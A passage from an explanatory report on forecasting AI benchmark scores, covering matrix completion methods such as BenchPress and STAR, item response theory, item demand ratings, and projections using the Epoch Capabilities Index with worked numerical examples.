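Smola recommends a rule called facility location. It credits each benchmark with its highest correlation to any selected benchmark, counting negative correlations as zero, and picks the set with the largest total. In the chemistry example, selecting one chemistry test earns nearly full credit for all three. The rule was never significantly worse than the information-based rules or three simple baselines, and it was significantly better than each in about half to two-thirds of the comparisons. But selecting a test that resembles no other, as a truly novel benchmark would, adds little to the total, and that test's scores can't be predicted from the others either.

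Smola found that low-rank matrix completion did not predict significantly better than the linear regression when using the benchmarks that facility location selected. The choice of method therefore seems to matter less than having informative scores.

### Predicting releases from earlier models

The most realistic test of BenchPress trains it only on models released before the one whose scores it predicts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran this test on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each model, they revealed 1, 5 or 10 of its scores at random and predicted the others. The median model's error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

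With one score, the error is nearly as large as that from guessing the benchmark's average in the random holdout. This makes sense because aᵢ is then the model's standardized score on a single test. A few more scores estimate the model's level much better.

The improvement from five scores to ten is harder to interpret, because the revealed scores again count as zero error. The median model of the 27 has 34 scores. When ten of those scores count as zero error, the reported median error falls between the seventh and eighth smallest of the 24 real errors, instead of between the 12th and 13th. The distortion is much worse for models with fewer scores, as the table shows.

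| Model | Scores in the matrix | Error with 1 revealed | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, ten of which were revealed. If BenchPress predicted all eleven hidden scores, the reported 0.5 is the smallest of its eleven errors. For the three models with the most scores, the ten revealed scores are about 15% of the total or less, and the errors are 4.2 to 5.7 points. A user with ten known scores should probably expect errors closer to that range, which also agrees better with the 4.6 points from the random holdout.

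The test was also easier than forecasting on the day of release, for two reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped any hidden score for which BenchPress could make no prediction, which would include scores on benchmarks on which no earlier model had been tested. The cutoff was also based on model release dates, so the training data could include an older model's score on a benchmark created after the cutoff.

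BenchPress was more accurate on this matrix than observational scaling laws, whose better version had a median error of 5.94 points in the random holdout. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos say scaling laws are better suited than BenchPress when the new model is stronger than any in the table and has no close match. This is usually the case when forecasting the next frontier score.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitting step with MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on more than a million artificial matrices with some entries hidden. Some of these matrices are low-rank and others have more complicated structure. The network learns to recognize a table's structure from its visible entries. It then fills in a new table in a single pass, with no further training.

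The results on benchmark scores are mixed. Using 15 known benchmarks, MatrixFormer explained more of the variance than kernel ridge, a flexible form of regression, on an early version of the BenchPress data and on a matrix pooled from nine leaderboards. It explained less on MMLU's subject tests and on a set of text-embedding tasks. The first two matrices are about a third full, while the MMLU matrix is complete and the embedding matrix is 77% full. Pretraining may therefore help most when data are scarce, but this is a guess based on only four matrices. An earlier pretrained network by some of the same researchers did far worse than Smola's linear regression.

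### What made predictions reliable

Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the conditions under which BenchPress works by comparing errors across models and benchmarks, and by deleting parts of the table to see whether the errors grew. A benchmark was easier to predict if

- it had scores from many models,
- another benchmark correlated closely with it, and
- its scores didn't vary much between models.

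When a benchmark launches, low variation in its scores is little help for prediction, since the scores may be similar only because they are all near zero. Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category did not significantly change prediction accuracy, so BenchPress apparently relies on benchmarks whose scores are correlated, whatever their subject.

A model's scores were easier to predict if many of its other scores were known, if the table included a very similar model, and if the training data included fairly recent models. Errors were also smaller for higher-scoring models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Removing other models from the same company had no clear effect. Neither did model size, although only 25 models had published parameter counts.

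Of the 132 benchmarks that shared at least five models with another benchmark, 127 had a correlation of 0.85 or more, positive or negative, with their closest match. Some of these correlations are less reliable than they look. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web research, but only five models, all frontier models, had scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that almost any two benchmarks will correlate in such a small group, because the strongest model tends to come first on both.

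Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained small neural networks to estimate how far off each BenchPress prediction would be, using most of these factors and the amount of disagreement between different prediction methods. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated error, and 3.10 points for the lowest 60%. A laboratory could use these estimates to decide which benchmarks it still needs to run. A benchmark would have little support by these measures on its release day, since it has few scores and nobody yet knows which older benchmarks it resembles.

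One of their experiments closely resembles predicting known models' scores on a new benchmark once a few results are in. For each of 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores, they set aside ten scores to predict and hid most of the others. This time, the revealed scores didn't count towards the error.

| Scores revealed on the benchmark | Median error (points) | Width of the 80% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
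| 5 | 5.83 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 4.96 | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.93 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.69 | 23.0 |

With five scores revealed, the median error was less than six points, which is encouraging. However, all 23 benchmarks were well established, and the design did not ensure that the hidden models were stronger than the revealed ones, as they usually would be in a forecast made at launch.

### Does it help to know the names?

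BenchPress isn't given the information that AIME is a mathematics competition or that GPT-5.1 is the successor to GPT-5. To test whether such information helps, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predict the scores hidden in the random holdout. Each prompt listed the target model's visible scores and gave five similar models as examples, including their scores on the target benchmark. One version of the prompt used the real model and benchmark names, and the other replaced them with labels such as "Benchmark A".

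GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points with real names and 4.70 with labels instead. BenchPress had a median error of 4.63, so close to GPT-5.5's result with labels that the scores alone may not contain much more useful information.

The real names reduced GPT-5.5's error by about a quarter. The scores came from public announcements and leaderboards, so GPT-5.5 may have remembered some of them from training. It may also have known which companies' models are good at coding, or that two benchmarks test similar skills. A newly released benchmark has no scores for it to remember, but knowing what the benchmark measures would still help.

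Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the advantage to memory of models and benchmarks. Their experiment can't separate remembered scores from broader knowledge, because it hid the models' and benchmarks' names together. Hiding only the models' names would have made it much harder to recall a particular score while still showing what each test was about. They could also have used only scores published after GPT-5.5's training data ended.

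In *STAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to this second design. They used scores on 28 benchmarks from 285 models that handle images as well as text. They kept all the scores for the 194 models released before January 2025 and removed 95% of the scores for the 91 newer ones. This left the newer models with 1.4 scores each on average, so the task was again to predict a new model's scores on old benchmarks. The language model making the judgments was GPT-5.1, whose knowledge cutoff they give as September 2024, before any of the test models came out.

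STAR begins with a version of PMF that also uses documents about each model and benchmark. It removes any benchmark scores from the documents, turns the text into a list of numbers, and learns to convert these numbers into a starting position for the model or benchmark. A model with very few scores can therefore start near models with similar descriptions instead of at zero.

GPT-5.1 then reviews the prediction by comparing the model with others from the same family and with models that have similar scores on other benchmarks. It proposes an adjustment and a confidence between 0 and 1, and STAR adds their product to the prediction. In one example, the statistical step predicted 95.65 for InternVL3-78B on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. GPT-5.1 compared this with the scores of similarly sized models, which were between 86.8 and 88.2, and STAR lowered the prediction to 88.65,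 within 0.15 points of the true score.

The mean absolute error was 8.18 points for ordinary PMF, 6.47 with the written information and 5.69 with GPT-5.1's adjustments. A language model that worked only from descriptions of the benchmarks had an error of 16.55, which was worse than the 13.01 from guessing the overall average score every time.

Wang and colleagues also tried other language models for the adjustments, including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, which was released in September 2024, too early for its training data to include the test models' scores. Its adjustments lowered the average of two error measures from 8.21 to 7.68, while GPT-5.1's lowered it to 7.22. About half of GPT-5.1's improvement is therefore possible without training on the scores. The other half may come from GPT-5.1's greater ability rather than from having trained on them.

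These errors look smaller than those of BenchPress with one known score, but the missing scores were easier to predict. About three-quarters of the cells in the full matrix had scores, and several benchmarks were near-duplicates. MMBench appears four times, as two versions in both English and Chinese, so a model's score on one can closely predict its scores on the other three. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged such duplicates to avoid this.

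Wang and colleagues also hid whole categories of benchmarks (mathematics, Chinese and reading text in images), so that each method had to predict how known models would do on benchmarks with no scores. The combined error averaged 44.0 points for PMF, 42.6 for PMF with the written information and 16.6 for the full STAR system.

Much of that gap arises because PMF fails badly when the column has no scores. It can't learn the benchmark's general level, and its errors of around 44 points are about what it would make by predicting scores near zero. Language-model judgment greatly improved the statistical prediction, but the resulting error of 16.6 isn't obviously better than guessing the overall average, which ignores both the model and the benchmark. That guess had a combined error of 14.6 in the earlier test on new models, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the hidden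 cells were different.

The models in this last test still had scores on the other benchmarks. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested predictions of a future model's score on a newly released benchmark.

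## What can be predicted for a benchmark with few scores or none?

Matrix completion can predict scores on a benchmark fairly well once the benchmark has a handful of results, but it can't predict scores for a benchmark with no results, however many are available for other benchmarks.

### What an empty column leaves out

BenchPress needs a benchmark's mean and standard deviation to convert its standardized predictions into percentages, and a benchmark with no scores has neither. With no scores to fit, the penalty also pulls the benchmark's factor weights, vⱼ₁ and vⱼ₂, to zero. The prediction then reduces to aᵢ, the model's average on the benchmarks it has taken.

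That average is enough to rank the models, as long as the new benchmark rewards general capability as nearly all the older ones do, but it is not enough to predict their scores. Suppose a model is one standard deviation above average. If the new benchmark's logits have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the model will score 88%. If the mean is −4, it will score 4.7%, and if the standard deviation is then 2 instead of 1, it will score 12%. The scores on older benchmarks are the same in all three cases. The new benchmark's mean and standard deviation are therefore what statisticians call unidentified, meaning that different values fit the data equally well, and adding more scores on old benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. This is why ordinary matrix factorization did so badly when Wang and colleagues removed every score from whole benchmarks.

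Published accuracy figures rarely include this failure because researchers first remove benchmarks with few scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos required minimum numbers of scores that excluded 171 of their 304 distinct benchmarks, and several stricter minimums gave lower errors. The remaining benchmarks are those that many developers had already adopted.

Once some scores arrive, they have to determine the benchmark's mean, its standard deviation and its two factor weights. On the logit scale, the prediction is a sum of four terms, each with one unknown. Without noise, four scores from suitably different models would be just enough to find the unknowns, with none left to check the fit. ARC-AGI-3 had four launch scores, but they were all close to zero and all from leading models.

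Launch scores can also bias predictions when they come only from leading models. BenchPress treats the mean of a benchmark's visible scores as the level of an average model, so it will tend to overestimate the scores of weaker models.

*Certifiable Evaluation*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, proves that if a score matrix has rank r, results on fewer than r tasks can't support any useful guarantee about a model's performance on other tasks. The same reasoning works with models and tasks swapped, so a guarantee for a new benchmark would need scores from at least r models. The paper estimates an effective rank of 8 for its table of 157 models and 86 tasks, and most benchmarks have scores from fewer than 8 models at launch. A forecaster who wants only a likely answer can use fewer models by assuming that the new benchmark resembles the old ones.

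### An early test with whole tasks held out

Some studies hold out "whole tasks", but this may not test prediction for a benchmark with no scores. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks contributed by many researchers. The results covered 51 models from six families on 313 tasks. Their best predictor was a small neural network that took as inputs the model's family and number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

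When they hid results at random, the network explained more than 95% of the variance in the hidden scores. This was a fairly easy test, because a model's score with two worked examples might be hidden while its scores on the same task with one and three were visible. They then hid every result for a chosen set of model families on a chosen set of tasks. The network explained 86% of the variance in this test, leaving roughly three times as much unexplained.

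Even then, no column was empty, because the other families had scores on the hidden tasks. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the training data included every family and every task at least once. The network identified a task only by a label, so it would have had no information about a task that no model had been tested on. Its errors were often overestimates, and in several cases it predicted a sudden gain in ability that did not happen.

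### One score and a borrowed slope

The problem becomes more manageable if a forecaster ignores the factor weights and describes each model by a single capability index. A benchmark then has only two unknowns:

logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

The difficulty is the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%, and the slope is how much the logit rises with each point of capability. One launch score gives one equation, which can't determine both. But a forecaster can use the average slope of older benchmarks and then calculate the difficulty from the launch score.

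Suppose a model with a capability of 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark, which is a logit of −3.89. The table shows the predictions for other models under three borrowed slopes. All the numbers are invented.

| Borrowed slope | Score at capability 140 | At 160 | At 170 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 5.3% | 13% | 189 |
| 0.15 | 0.5% | 8.4% | 29% | 176 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 20% | 75% | 166 |

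For weaker models, the choice of slope hardly matters in percentage points, since they all score below 1%. For a model 20 points stronger, the choice makes the difference between a predicted score of 13% and one of 75%. The launch score determines predictions only for models close in strength to the one it came from, and predictions for models further away depend on the borrowed slope.

### More scores, and why those near zero count for little

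A second score from a model of different capability gives an estimate of the slope, which is the difference between the two scores' logits divided by the difference between the models' capabilities. The estimate's accuracy depends on how far apart the models are in capability and how precisely each score determines its logit.

For a test of n questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of the logit is about 1/√(np(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction. With 100 questions, this is 0.2 at a score of 50%, 0.33 at 10%, 0.7 at 2% and 1.0 at 1%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) uses the same quantity, p(1−p), to choose test questions. A question that a model has a 50% chance of getting right provides about 13 times as much information about the model's ability as an equally discriminating question with a 2% chance.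 The ratio is the same when the ability is known and the difficulty is being estimated.

A score of zero only sets a lower limit on a benchmark's difficulty. A model that fails all 100 questions could have a true success rate as high as 3%, but the rate could also be 0.003%. With a slope of 0.15, the model would need about 23 more capability points to score 50% in the first case and about 69 more in the second.

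Questions that every model fails create the same problem within a test. Krumdick and colleagues leave them out when fitting their statistical model, then predict that any other model will fail them too. This is sensible for models of similar strength, but on a new benchmark where every model scores zero, it would forecast zero for all future models.

### Shrinking the slope

With two or three launch scores, a forecaster has two estimates of the slope: a noisy one from the new benchmark and a typical one from older benchmarks. Shrinkage combines them in a weighted average. The weight on the new benchmark's own estimate is

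w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of slopes across older benchmarks and s is the standard error of the new estimate. If older benchmarks all have similar slopes, τ is small and the typical slope gets most of the weight. If the new estimate is precise, s is small and the new benchmark's own slope does.

Suppose slopes on older benchmarks average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and two models ten capability points apart take a new 100-question benchmark. The table compares two possible results that give almost the same slope.

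| Scores | Estimated slope | Standard error | Weight on estimate | Slope after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 8% | 0.215 | 0.107 | 18% | 0.16 |
| 30% and 79% | 0.217 | 0.033 | 70% | 0.20 |

Scores in the middle of the range move the slope most of the way to the new estimate, but scores near the floor change it only a little, even though one model scored eight times as high as the other.

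This calculation counts only the noise from having 100 questions, but models also differ in ways that a single index misses. If each model's logit typically deviates from the line by another 0.5, the weights fall to 13% and 29%. The weight is also lower when the launch models are close in strength. With scores of 50% and 60% from two models only two points apart on the index, it would be about 11% even without that extra variation. Launch scores usually come from the best available models, which tend to be close together, so a forecaster at launch will mostly use the borrowed slope.

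Shrinkage reduces the average error if the new benchmark is like a random draw from the older ones. It can increase the error if the benchmark is unusual, because it gives little weight to the few scores that might show this. Shrinking toward the average slope of benchmarks with a similar format would help, but there are fewer of those, so their average is less certain.

### Running a few test items

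A forecaster with access to the new benchmark's questions, or items, can run several existing models on them instead of waiting for others to publish scores. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, seems to greatly reduce the number of items each model needs to answer. It applies the S-shaped curve to each item, with a separate difficulty and slope for each, so a test-taker's answers to a few well-chosen items can be used to estimate the score on the whole test.

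Krumdick and colleagues ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They described each model by a general ability, which affects every item, and a few more specific ones. To test a new model, their method starts from the typical abilities of earlier models. It repeatedly picks the item whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions and updates its ability estimates after each answer. After 16 items, it predicted the model's scores on 112 held-out tasks with a mean absolute error of less than seven points. Taking the length of each item into account cut the text a model had to process to reach this accuracy from 141,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 22,000.

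Those 112 tasks were not new benchmarks, though. In each of 20 random splits, Krumdick and colleagues set aside ten models for testing and gave the method every answer from the other 55, including those on the held-out tasks, to estimate how hard the items were. The result is therefore evidence about predicting a new model's scores on old benchmarks. The study also split the models at random, not by release date, and left reasoning models out of its main analysis.

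Part of the seven-point error is unavoidable. The study measured each score on 128 items, so even a forecaster who knew that a model's real success rate was 70% would miss the measured score by about three points on average.

When no model has taken a benchmark, the difficulty of its items is unknown, so the tester can't choose them adaptively and has to pick items at random and count the correct answers. One of the study's comparisons gives an idea of how much less accurate this is. For each task, the method could test a model on some of the items and predict its score on the rest. The last column gives predictions based only on the share of correct answers, pulled towards other models' average on the task.

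| Items run | Error with item difficulties (points) | Error from the adjusted share correct (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 64 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 128 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The adjustment is equivalent to adding five items answered at the other models' average rate. If the others average 40% and a model gets all four of its items right, its estimate is (5 × 0.4 + 4)/9, or 67%. A new benchmark has no such average, so the error with four items would be larger than 14 points. With 64 items or more, the adjustment makes little difference. A forecaster could therefore estimate an existing model's score to within about five points from 64 random items, with no earlier results. Doing this for models of different strengths would also let the forecaster estimate the slope, unless they all score near zero.

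### Rating what each item demands

The other substitute for missing scores is a description of the items. The most developed version of this approach is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. ADeLe has 18 scales for rating an item's demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual an item is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+" and has written criteria for every level. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates the items, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

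The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, argues that fixed scales avoid a weakness of factor models. A factor model can detect an ability only if the AI models in the table differ in it, so it misses any ability they all lack. A new benchmark may well test such an ability. A rating scale can include it in advance, if its designers think of it.

To predict a model's scores, the developers first run it on 16,108 rated items from 20 benchmarks to measure how its success rate falls as each demand rises. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, for example, has ability levels of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical item from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, and the model scores 90.5% on the benchmark. The harder part of OlymMATH, an olympiad-style set, demands levels of around 4 and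 sometimes 5, and the model scores 13.3%. It scores 61.8% on the easier OlymMATH problems and 59.1% on GPQA, which demands less reasoning than those problems but much more knowledge of science.

To predict scores, Zhou and colleagues train a random forest, an average of many decision trees, for each model. The forest takes an item's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and gives the probability that the model will succeed on the item. Averaging these probabilities over a new benchmark's items gives the model's predicted score, even if no model has been scored on that benchmark.

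The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues tests this on 15 models under three conditions and compares it with two predictors that use the items' text directly. The first number in each cell is the AUROC, the chance that an item the model got right received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. The second number is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates among items with similar predictions. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

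| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

Here the predictor saw no model's answers on the held-out benchmarks. Predictions from the demand ratings lost some accuracy but held up much better than those from the alternatives, one of which did no better than chance. This is good evidence that item descriptions can partly replace missing scores.

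It is weaker evidence about the error in a benchmark's overall score. Both measures concern single items, and when calibration is calculated across several benchmarks, overestimates on one can offset underestimates on another. A calibration error of 0.04 therefore doesn't mean each benchmark's predicted score would be within four points of its actual score.

The decline also varied between models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell from 0.88 on random items to 0.83 on unseen benchmarks, but for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses partly to having only 20 benchmarks, which leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and partly to a shortage of very hard items. o1 answered 84% of all items correctly, and the best models often succeeded even on items rated 5.

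That shortage matters for hard new benchmarks. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a success rate lower than those of the hardest items there. If most items on a new benchmark are harder than those, the forest will probably predict too high a score. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of criteria to divide the items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. They would also need more items at those levels that some models fail and others pass.

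The ratings might also improve a borrowed slope. One of the rating scales, volume, is higher when a single item bundles many small steps. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each addition right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass 5.6% of such items. At 95% per addition, it will pass 60%. This is a gain of 3.2 on the logit scale, compared with 1.8 if the additions are marked separately. A benchmark of long, all-or-nothing tasks could therefore have a steeper slope than the typical older test, and its scores could rise from near zero faster than a borrowed slope would suggest.

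Ratings can also make a small sample of items more informative. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the ADeLe scales to choose which benchmark items to run. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, it cuts the cost of testing by a factor of 18 with a mean absolute error of 2.9%, and it needs no earlier results from other models. Unlike adaptive testing, it can therefore be used on the day a benchmark is released, but only for models that already exist.

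## How is a new benchmark's score projected for future models?

To project a future model's score, a forecaster needs an estimate of how capable the model will be and a rule for converting that capability into a score. A capability index can supply both. The main one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a statistical model that Ho and colleagues developed. Epoch AI refits the statistical model as new results come in.

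### One scale for models and benchmarks

The statistical model predicts each score as

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the inverse of the logit. This is the same rule as the one for borrowing a slope, except that the capabilities are now unknown too. The fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time, from the scores alone.

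Overlapping results make it possible to place models on a common scale even if they have never taken the same test. Suppose model P scores 30% and model Q scores 70% on an old test, while on a harder test Q scores 10% and model R scores 40%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, Q is 17 points above P on the common scale and R is 18 points above Q, so R is 35 points above P. The same scores show that the harder test is about 30 points more difficult than the old one.

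One shared model is enough to compare two tests' difficulties if their slopes are known, but comparing the slopes takes at least two shared models. If two models' logits differ by 1 on one test and by 2 on another, the second test's slope is twice the first's.

Real scores don't agree this neatly, so the fit uses the values that come closest to matching all of them. Ho and colleagues used least squares on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since these models do little to link the benchmarks together.

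Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the ECI now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. The fit assumes that the slopes of all benchmarks come from a common distribution and estimates from the data how much they vary, so it pulls uncertain slopes towards typical ones. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

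| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that gained 14 points would go from 20% to about 83% on ARC-AGI, but only to about 43% on WeirdML.

### Anchoring the scale

Scores depend only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so they can't determine where the scale's zero is. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change any predictions. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged, so the size of a point is arbitrary too.

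Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. One unit on the older scale therefore equals about 24 ECI points.

The choice of anchors does not affect a score forecast. If someone doubled the size of a point, slopes would double and the frontier would advance half as many points a year. Their product, the rate at which the frontier model's logit rises, would stay the same.

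### The forecast in three steps

The forecaster first places the new benchmark on the capability scale. To do this, the forecaster looks up the index values of the models with launch scores, converts the scores to logits and fits a straight line to the logits against the index values. The line's slope is the benchmark's slope, and the capability at which the line crosses zero is the benchmark's difficulty. If the launch scores are too few or too low to determine the slope, the forecaster has to use one from older benchmarks.

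The second step is to project the capability of the best model on the target date. Epoch AI fits a line through the 13 models that had the highest ECI when they came out, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 170 on 1 January 2027. The 90% prediction interval for that date is 166 to 176. It accounts for the scatter of models around the line and the uncertainty in the index values, which Epoch AI estimates by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index.

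The third step is to put the projected capability into the benchmark's curve and read off the score.

Suppose three models with capabilities of 140, 145 and 150 score 4%, 9% and 18% on a new benchmark. Their logits are −3.18, −2.31 and −1.52. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.166 per point and passes through −2.34 at a capability of 145, so the difficulty is about 159. At 14 points a year, the frontier would go from 150 to 165 in about 13 months. The predicted logit at 165 is −2.34 + 0.166 × 20 = 0.99, which corresponds to a score of 73%.

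| Capability | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 155 | 34% |
| 160 | 54% |
| 165 | 73% |
| 170 | 86% |

The projected line applies to models that set a new record, so it can overstate the frontier between records. At the end of August 2026, the line was at 165, but the strongest model in Epoch AI's data was still Claude Fable 5, released in June with an ECI of 162.5. In the invented example, an ECI 2.5 points lower would reduce the forecast from 73% to 64%.

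### How uncertain the projection is

A small error in the launch scores grows as the line extends beyond them. For a straight line fitted to n points, the standard error of its height at x₀ is

s × √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in each logit, the xᵢ are the launch models' capabilities and x̄ is their mean. The first term under the root comes from uncertainty in the line's overall height. The second comes from uncertainty in its slope. It grows with the square of the distance from x̄ and is smaller when the launch models' capabilities are more spread out.

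In the example, n is 3, x̄ is 145 and the squared deviations add up to 50. At a capability of 165, the first term is 0.33 and the second is 400/50 = 8, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the slope. The square root of the sum is 2.89. If the noise is 0.3 logits, the standard error is 0.87, and one standard error either side of the forecast spans 53–86%. The future model's own score will also deviate from the line. Adding 1 under the root to allow for this widens the range slightly, to 52–87%. For the line alone, two standard errors either side span 32–94%.

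The future model's capability is also uncertain. A standard error of three points, roughly what Epoch AI's interval for January 2027 implies, corresponds to 0.5 logits at this slope. Combining this with the error in the line gives a range of about 50% to 88%. Most of the uncertainty in this example is about the benchmark rather than the future model.

A noise level of 0.3 logits is fairly optimistic. On a test with 100 questions, chance alone gives standard errors of 0.51, 0.35 and 0.26 logits for scores of 4%, 9% and 18%. Models also have individual strengths and weaknesses. Before seeing any data, Epoch AI assumes that scores on a typical benchmark deviate from the curve by about 10 points when the expected score is 50%, and by less near the ends. At an expected score of 9%, this assumption equals 0.7 logits. If the noise were that large at every score, the range in the example would be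 26% to 95%.

The forecaster can't estimate the noise from the three launch scores alone. They happen to lie almost exactly on a line, and using their distances from it would give a noise level of 0.03 logits and a forecast range of 71% to 74%. But a line fitted to only three points nearly always passes close to them, so the forecaster should take the noise level from older benchmarks.

The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 are much less informative than the invented ones. The benchmark's makers tested four models, whose ECI values range from 152.1 to 156.5 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. A line fitted to the logits of their scores has a slope of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.24, so the true slope could be zero. The ECI values are uncertain too, with 90% intervals three to five points wide, similar to the gap between the weakest and strongest of the four models.

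### One number per model

The projection assumes that two models with the same index value will get the same score on a benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, and they tested the assumption by comparing fitted scores with real ones. The fit explained 71% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. But on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

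The forecast therefore depends partly on which company has the best model and what that company has worked on. Epoch AI also publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its example is a model that performs like a 160 in mathematics but has a general index of 155. If the invented benchmark were a mathematics test and the future model had the same five-point advantage, the forecast would be 86% instead of 73%. Forecasters should probably use the index that matches a new benchmark's subject, if there is one.

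Individual models' strengths also tend to push the frontier score above the curve, because it is the best of many results. According to Ho and colleagues, the top ten models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about five ECI points. If ten models all had a capability of 165 and their logits varied around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of them would score about 81% on average. Real models differ more in capability, so the effect should be smaller, but a forecast for one typical model will still be somewhat too low for the frontier.

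### The shape of the curve

More seriously, existing data barely test the curve's shape. Ho and colleagues also fitted a version in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% and stay flat on either side. It explained 86.8% of the variance, compared with 86.4% for the sigmoid version, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation.

A straight line and a sigmoid give very different forecasts for the invented benchmark. A straight line fitted to the scores of 4%, 9% and 18% comes within about 1.3 points of each, well inside the chance error of a 100-question test. At a capability of 165, the line predicts 38%, roughly half the sigmoid forecast. Fitting the whole matrix with straight lines would change the models' index values a little, but not enough to remove the 35-point difference. The sigmoid is easier to defend because low scores tend to rise at an increasing rate as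 models improve, as they do in this example. But its good fit to the whole matrix doesn't show that it is reliable for projecting low scores upwards.

The statistical model assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and how stretched it is. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Lewis doubts this because it means that, on every benchmark, a rise from 22% to 37% represents as much progress as a rise from 88% to 95%. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would still rank models but would no longer fix the distances between them. Lewis concludes that the ECI can't show how much more capable one model is than another.

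Epoch AI agrees in its *FAQ* that a single ECI value means nothing by itself, but says that differences between values are meaningful. It describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

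Forecasters use ECI only to get from dates to scores, so they don't need to settle whether its points measure "true" capability. For this to work, the frontier's ECI has to keep rising linearly over time, and the logit of the new benchmark's score has to keep rising linearly with ECI. Lewis's doubt about the shared shape applies to the second relationship.
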